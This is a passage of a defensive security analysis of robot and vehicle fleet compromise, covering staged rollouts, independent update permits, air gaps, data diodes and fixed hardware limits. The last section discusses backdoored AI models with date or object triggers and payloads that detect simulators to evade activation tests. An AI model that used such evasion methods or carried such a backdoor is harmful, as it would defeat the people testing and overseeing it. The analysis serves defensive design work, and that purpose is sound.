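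Other makers have said even less. DJI sent out its vacuum repairs on two dates, which might mean two waves or two separate repairs. Stellantis withdrew the Jeep update that cut drive power, but only after it had reached owners on the road. A maker could publish the size of its first wave, how long it waits before the next one and the limits at which it would halt, without helping an attacker much. Owners and regulators could then judge whether the stages were adequate.

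### Looking for dormant payloads

Waiting between stages won't reveal a payload set to activate after the rollout, but activation tests might. Testers run the new software on isolated machines, give it false dates, places and messages, and check for unexpected behaviour. Trying every day of the next three years takes about 1,100 runs, which a simulator can easily manage. If the payload also requires the robot to be in one of 50 cities, the tests take 55,000 runs. If it waits for a long secret message, testers have no realistic chance of guessing it. Attackers can also write code that detects a simulator and does nothing there.

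Choosing the tests at random makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for them. Inspectors could also take robots out of service at random and compare their software's fingerprints with those of the approved release. If an intruder has put an altered file on 5% of the fleet, checking 60 robots will find at least one altered copy 95% of the time. This would catch an intruder who gives the test group a clean version. The check is much weaker against a narrow attack. If only 20 robots in 10,000 have the altered file, it finds one only 11% of the time. It also can't catch malicious code in the approved release itself, because every fingerprint would match.

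### A waiting period the vendor can't shorten

An outside company can also require a vendor to release updates in stages. Microsoft (2025) now requires partner companies that make security products for Windows to release updates in waves, with monitoring. This slows down a careless vendor, but the vendor still runs the waves itself, so the rule doesn't stop an intruder on the vendor's servers.

A stronger design would give an independent laboratory its own signing key. Each robot would install an update only if the update had the vendor's signature and a permit signed by the laboratory, which would name the robots that may install it and the earliest date they may do so. The laboratory would first issue permits for 100 robots, and for the others only after the waiting period. An intruder at the vendor could not bring the date forward. The laboratory couldn't send its own software, because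 it wouldn't have the vendor's key.

The laboratory would make the best use of the delay by rebuilding the software from source, running activation tests and watching the first robots with its own instruments. A delay does little good if nobody looks closely during it. Freund found the xz backdoor only because he was already running the new version. If every user had waited a month to install it, the backdoor might have gone unnoticed for a month longer.

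An outside laboratory would also be a new common cause of failure. If it went offline, no robot could receive a repair, and if several makers used it, the outage would affect all their fleets at once. Urgent repairs would need a faster route, perhaps with approval from two people at the laboratory and one at the vendor. The robots would have to check the permits with software that an ordinary update can't replace, or the first harmful update could switch off the check on the robots that installed it.

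A permit covers only what the robot installs. An intruder in the backend could still send a destination or a stop command to the whole fleet, because robots act on those immediately. The robot itself would have to enforce limits on such commands, such as staying out of certain areas whatever commands the server sends.

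## Would air-gapping contain a compromise?

An air-gapped machine has no network connection to outside systems, so an intruder in the backend can't send it a false destination or a stop command. Requiring permits for updates doesn't block such commands.

In 2026 hackers got into the central refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets and changed the temperatures, so the shops had to throw away spoiled food, according to The Korea Times' *French fridge hack highlights need for connected equipment security in Korea* (2026). The Korean chains Emart and Lotte Mart said they didn't face this risk because each store manages its own refrigerators. The Korean refrigerators may have as many flaws as the French ones, but an intruder would have to attack them store by store.

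### What still gets in

Without a connection, an entire fleet can't receive a harmful update overnight. If a vendor's technicians visit 200 robots a day, they need 50 days to update 10,000. This amounts to a staged rollout that an intruder on the vendor's servers can't speed up. If a fault took a week to appear, it would have reached about 1,400 robots by then. But a dormant payload set to a date after the rollout would still activate in all 10,000 at once, because it needs only the robot's clock.

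Air-gapping also slows the response to faults. Nobody can remotely order disconnected robots to stop when a fault appears, and the vendor may not hear about the fault until a customer phones.

Machines also arrive with firmware, libraries and perhaps an AI model already installed, and plants keep adding programs afterwards. Trend Micro's *Rogue Automation* describes an online store that distributed software for heavy industrial machines. It also reports design flaws that are difficult to fix and could let an attacker hide harmful functions in robots and other programmable machines. If a technician downloads a program and carries it to an isolated robot on a USB stick, any malicious code added by the supplier, or by someone who broke into the supplier, goes with it.

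### Three infections that crossed on foot

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in June 2010. It was built to sabotage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems were reportedly not connected to the internet. It could spread on USB sticks, and it probably reached the plant through infected suppliers. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US think tank, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran admitted damage to only a limited number.

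Stuxnet didn't need live orders because its developers had built the whole plan into the malware. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the plant's operators normal readings. The developers could plan this because they knew in detail which equipment the plant used. An attacker can therefore use removable media to redirect isolated machines, but has to work out the plan in advance and can't correct it later. Planning in advance is easier for centrifuges, which stay in one place and do one thing, than for robots that move among people.

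Stuxnet also spread far beyond its target, to roughly 100,000 computers by late September 2010, but did no comparable damage elsewhere because it targeted one particular set-up. Testing it on an ordinary machine would have revealed little about what it did at Natanz.

In 2008 an infected flash drive in a laptop at a base in the Middle East brought malware onto the networks of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in that region. In 2010 William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the malware on the drive and that it had spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. The Pentagon banned USB drives in November 2008 but later relaxed the ban, and the clean-up took about 14 months.

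The purpose in that case was theft. A USB stick can carry malware into a secret network in seconds, but the stolen files then have to reach the thief through some connection or on another stick. Lynn didn't disclose whether any did. Sabotage doesn't require getting data out, so an air gap protects less against it than against spying. Most of the harm that a redirected fleet could do resembles sabotage.

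In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly Predator and Reaper drones remotely. Wired, which broke the story, reported that the malware recorded what crews typed and kept coming back after technicians removed it. The Air Force continued flights and described the malware as a common program for stealing login details, a nuisance rather than a threat to operations. It said the malware had been on portable hard drives approved for moving information between systems, and that the affected computers were separate from those that pilots use to fly the drones.

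Nobody seems to have aimed this program at drones. Crews used portable drives for routine work, such as loading new maps, so ordinary criminal malware could cross the air gap by accident. The Air Force's account serves its own interests but is plausible. If it is right, a second separation inside the base, between support computers and flight controls, protected the aircraft.

### Disconnected machines keep their old flaws

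Office computers last about three to five years, but factory control systems often last 10 to 15 and sometimes more than 20, according to Response.jp's *止められないロボットをどう守るのか？*. Plants schedule stops days or weeks ahead and don't normally allow the restart that an update may require. The vendor and the plant both have to test each update first. Some plants run operating systems that their makers no longer patch.

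These figures cover how long equipment lasts, not how long known flaws stay unpatched, which plants rarely publish. TrendAI reports that researchers had found outdated software on industrial robots as early as 2017. As a rough estimate, if a plant installs new controller software once every three years, a fix released at a random time waits 18 months on average, far longer than attackers need to exploit the flaw.

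Fixes may also stop. From December 2027, companies that sell connected products in the EU, including robots, must provide free security updates, generally for at least five years, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots*. A robot arm that works for 15 years could spend the last ten without them.

An air gap lowers the risk of compromise only if it makes machines harder to reach by a larger factor than missed updates make them easier to take over. In an invented example, an intruder has a 20% chance each year of reaching a plant's robots if they are connected and a 2% chance if they aren't. An intruder who reaches them takes over up-to-date robots 15% of the time and robots that have missed updates 90% of the time. If only the connected robots are kept up to date, the yearly risk of a takeover is 3% for the connected plant and 1.8% for the disconnected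 one. Missing updates makes the robots six times as easy to take over (0.9 ÷ 0.15), so disconnection has to make them more than six times as hard to reach.

Many plants probably overestimate how isolated they are. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* points out that poorly segmented networks were part of the danger of the Universal Robots flaw. Unplugging the network cable also doesn't air-gap a machine that has wireless connections. Hookii's mowers had their own mobile modems, and Unitree's robots accepted commands by Bluetooth.

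The case for disconnection is stronger for a whole fleet than for one plant, because an intruder has to break into each disconnected plant separately. Danfoss, the Danish company that supplied the French refrigeration controls, blamed the attack on outdated equipment that had not received security updates. Because that equipment was also centrally controlled, the intruders could use an old flaw in many places at once.

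### Updates only at the depot

Robotaxis need a network to operate, but they don't have to accept new software on the road. The company could install updates only by cable, at the depots where the cars charge, after a person has approved them. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars and a worker spends three minutes on each, one update would take 1,000 hours of work. Updating every two weeks would need about 15 full-time workers, a small cost for a fleet of that size. Most cars return within a day, so the delay would be short.

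Accepting updates only at the depot protects the cars only if hardware enforces the rule. For example, a car's computer could be physically unable to overwrite its programs unless a switch in the charging bay allows it. If the rule were a software setting, an intruder who could change the car's software remotely could change the setting too. Even with a hardware switch, an intruder in the backend can still reach all the cars in one night if the depot's server automatically fetches every new release from there.

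A worker who presses a button 150 times a shift to approve updates will soon stop looking, so it would be better to have one supervisor approve each release for the whole depot, after checking its fingerprint against a copy from outside the vendor's network. That would expose a file that an intruder had swapped on the server, but not malicious code that the vendor itself had signed and released, as SolarWinds did.

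Private cars have no depot. Carmakers could require owners to approve updates in person, and many already do, but owners cannot judge brake firmware. Returning to dealer visits would slow repairs for millions of cars.

### Links that carry data in one direction

A data diode is a device that lets data pass in only one direction. One common design has a light source at one end of a fibre-optic cable and a light sensor at the other, with no equipment for sending anything back, so software cannot reverse the flow.

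If the diode points outwards, a robot arm can send its temperature, faults and software version to the vendor but cannot receive commands or updates by that route. The vendor keeps most of the monitoring it would lose with a full air gap, and could notice that arms in several plants were behaving oddly. Someone at each plant would then have to act on the vendor's warning. US nuclear power plants use one-way links to send out data from their control systems.

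A data diode that points inwards lets data in but not out. It would have made it harder for the malware of 2008 to send data out, but it would let a harmful update straight in. An outward-pointing diode is the useful kind for a fleet, and it suits machines that stay in one place and do planned work. A robotaxi needs traffic in both directions because it has to receive ride requests.

### Driving without the server

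A connected machine can be built to cope safely when its connection fails. China moved to require this after the Wuhan outage. A draft national standard from June 2026 would require automated driving systems to find a reasonable course of action with their onboard systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff, as 凤凰网科技 reported. The responsible ministry accepted comments from 17 to 24 June, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

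China issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide that its author compiled with the help of language models and doesn't consider authoritative. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the standard is mandatory and gives the same starting date. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 automation, where a person must be ready to take over, or Level 4, where the vehicle must drive without human help within set conditions.

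TechNode reports that the final text covers remote assistance. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the text also defines what should trigger a "minimum risk manoeuvre" and how the car should carry it out. Neither account quotes the final clause on lost connections, so the wording may have changed since the draft.

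According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, manufacturers have to pass an audit of their safety documents and independent tests in simulation, on a closed course and on public roads. Disconnecting one car would not reproduce what happened in Wuhan. A regulator could test for that only in simulation or by having a company disconnect part of its fleet on a quiet night.

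Since 30 October 2026, Shanghai has required companies testing driverless vehicles to send staff to a stranded vehicle within 15 minutes and to employ one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three with permission. A fleet of 1,000 cars therefore needs at least 334 officers on duty. That many officers would probably prevent a queue like the one in San Francisco, but they can't help a car that has lost its connection.

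The ability to work offline also helps against an intruder. If cars need the backend to move safely, the company can't disconnect them from a compromised server without blocking the streets, and its staff may hesitate while the intruder keeps working. If the cars can finish their trips and drive to the depot on their own, the company can disconnect them as soon as it suspects a compromise. The new standard protects against losing the backend, but a connected car may still obey a false order from a compromised server unless it also refuses dangerous commands.

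### Limits that an update can't change

Some of a machine's limits don't depend on its software. If a mower's motor can't turn the wheels faster than walking pace, an intruder who rewrites all its code still can't make it go faster. The energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed, so a 90-kilogram mower carries 45 joules at one metre per second and 405 at three.

Many existing limits can be changed. DJI's limits on where its drones may fly were in the firmware, and the "1001" firmware removed them. On the Universal Robots arms that Chan, Chow and Tang describe, the limits on where and how the arm may move are password-protected settings. The company's update file also contains new firmware for the joints. An intruder with the password, or a harmful update that the arm accepted, might therefore be able to loosen the limits before using the arm.

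A separate safety controller is a small computer, with its own sensors and program, that can do nothing except stop the machine. It can be simple enough for engineers to test nearly every case. To protect against a harmful update, it must not receive software through the same update channel as the rest of the machine, and it must cut the power directly. Yarbo's red button apparently sent a stop request to the main computer instead.

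| Limit | Redirection it blocks | What it still allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safety controller | An arm swinging into an area where its sensors detect a person | Spoiled products, or a fleet that keeps stopping | Extra hardware and some false alarms |
| Top speed and force fixed in the motor | High-speed crashes and crushing force | Slow collisions and blocked roads | Slower work, and no freeway trips for a robotaxi |
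| Small battery | Trips beyond the machine's range | Anything within it | More time spent charging |
| Physical arming switch | Attacks with drones that no crew has armed | Attacks with drones that are already armed | Slower launches, with crews close to the weapons |

None of these limits stops a car from parking across a junction. A fleet needs enough staff to clear the road, or fewer machines in one place, to reduce the kind of harm that occurred in San Francisco and Wuhan. The limits help more against attempts to injure people, which can require only a single machine.

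Arming switches could protect a drone for more of its flight if the weapon had its own lock. American nuclear weapons have locks, separate from the aircraft carrying them, that prevent anyone from arming them without the right code. A similar lock on a drone's missile could require a person to send a new code before each shot. Jamming would then block the code and keep the drone from firing, so an army would be tempted to enter the code before take-off. If it did, the lock would no longer protect against anything that went wrong in the air.

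A safety certificate can also suggest that a limit covers more than it does. In Newspim's *AI 로봇의 시대, 안전인증만으로는 안전할 수 없다*, the law scholar Park Jung-in argues that today's tests may cover impact force, emergency stops and motor limits, but do not sufficiently cover a tampered AI model that no longer recognises people. A robot could pass its mechanical safety tests and still swing its arm at a worker it had classed as background. Park is right about limits that depend on recognising a person, such as slowing down when someone comes near, but a limit on force works whether or not the robot detects that it is touching somebody. The safest arrangement is therefore to let the AI model make the machine slower or more careful than the fixed limit requires, but never faster or less careful.

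From 20 January 2027, EU law will prohibit the control systems of machines, including robots, from creating dangerous situations when someone tampers with them, according to Response.jp's *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク、VicOneが実機を用いた攻撃デモで可視化…RoboNext2026*. A fixed limit is one of the easier ways for a maker to show compliance.

Fixed parts also have a drawback. If the safety controller has a fault, every machine of that model has it, and someone has to visit each one to repair the fault. An intruder who finds a way to trigger the controller can stop the whole fleet.

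### One model carried to every site

An owner might disconnect the robots in ten plants and still give them all the same AI model, trained at the developer's data centre and delivered on a disk. Nobody could command the robots all at once, but they would still share the model's mistakes and any backdoor in it.

An air gap narrows the choice of triggers. A backdoor that needs a particular phrase from the backend would stay inactive unless somebody on site entered the phrase, but one that reacts to a date, an object or a common event would still work. Stuxnet's developers had to write a fixed attack sequence for equipment they knew. A model that could plan for itself would need less preparation because it could adapt to each plant after it arrived.

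Current robot models can't plan like that. If a larger model on the company's servers does the planning, an air gap cuts the robots off from it. For now, this would considerably limit a misaligned AI system, but the robots would also lose their most useful ability. As onboard computers improve, companies will be able to put the planner in the robot, and an air gap will offer less protection.

Owners can make the copies more separate by installing them at different times. If ten plants install each new model a month apart, the first will have used it for nine months before the last installs it. Each plant can also test the model on its own products with its own staff. An ordinary fault would probably show up in the first plant or two, though a dormant payload might not.

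The developer also wants recordings of rare failures from the plants, because they improve the next model. Staff can carry the recordings out on disks. If the same disks return with the next update, they can bring in malware from the developer's office, much as portable drives spread malware at Creech. Using each disk only once, in one direction, costs very little.
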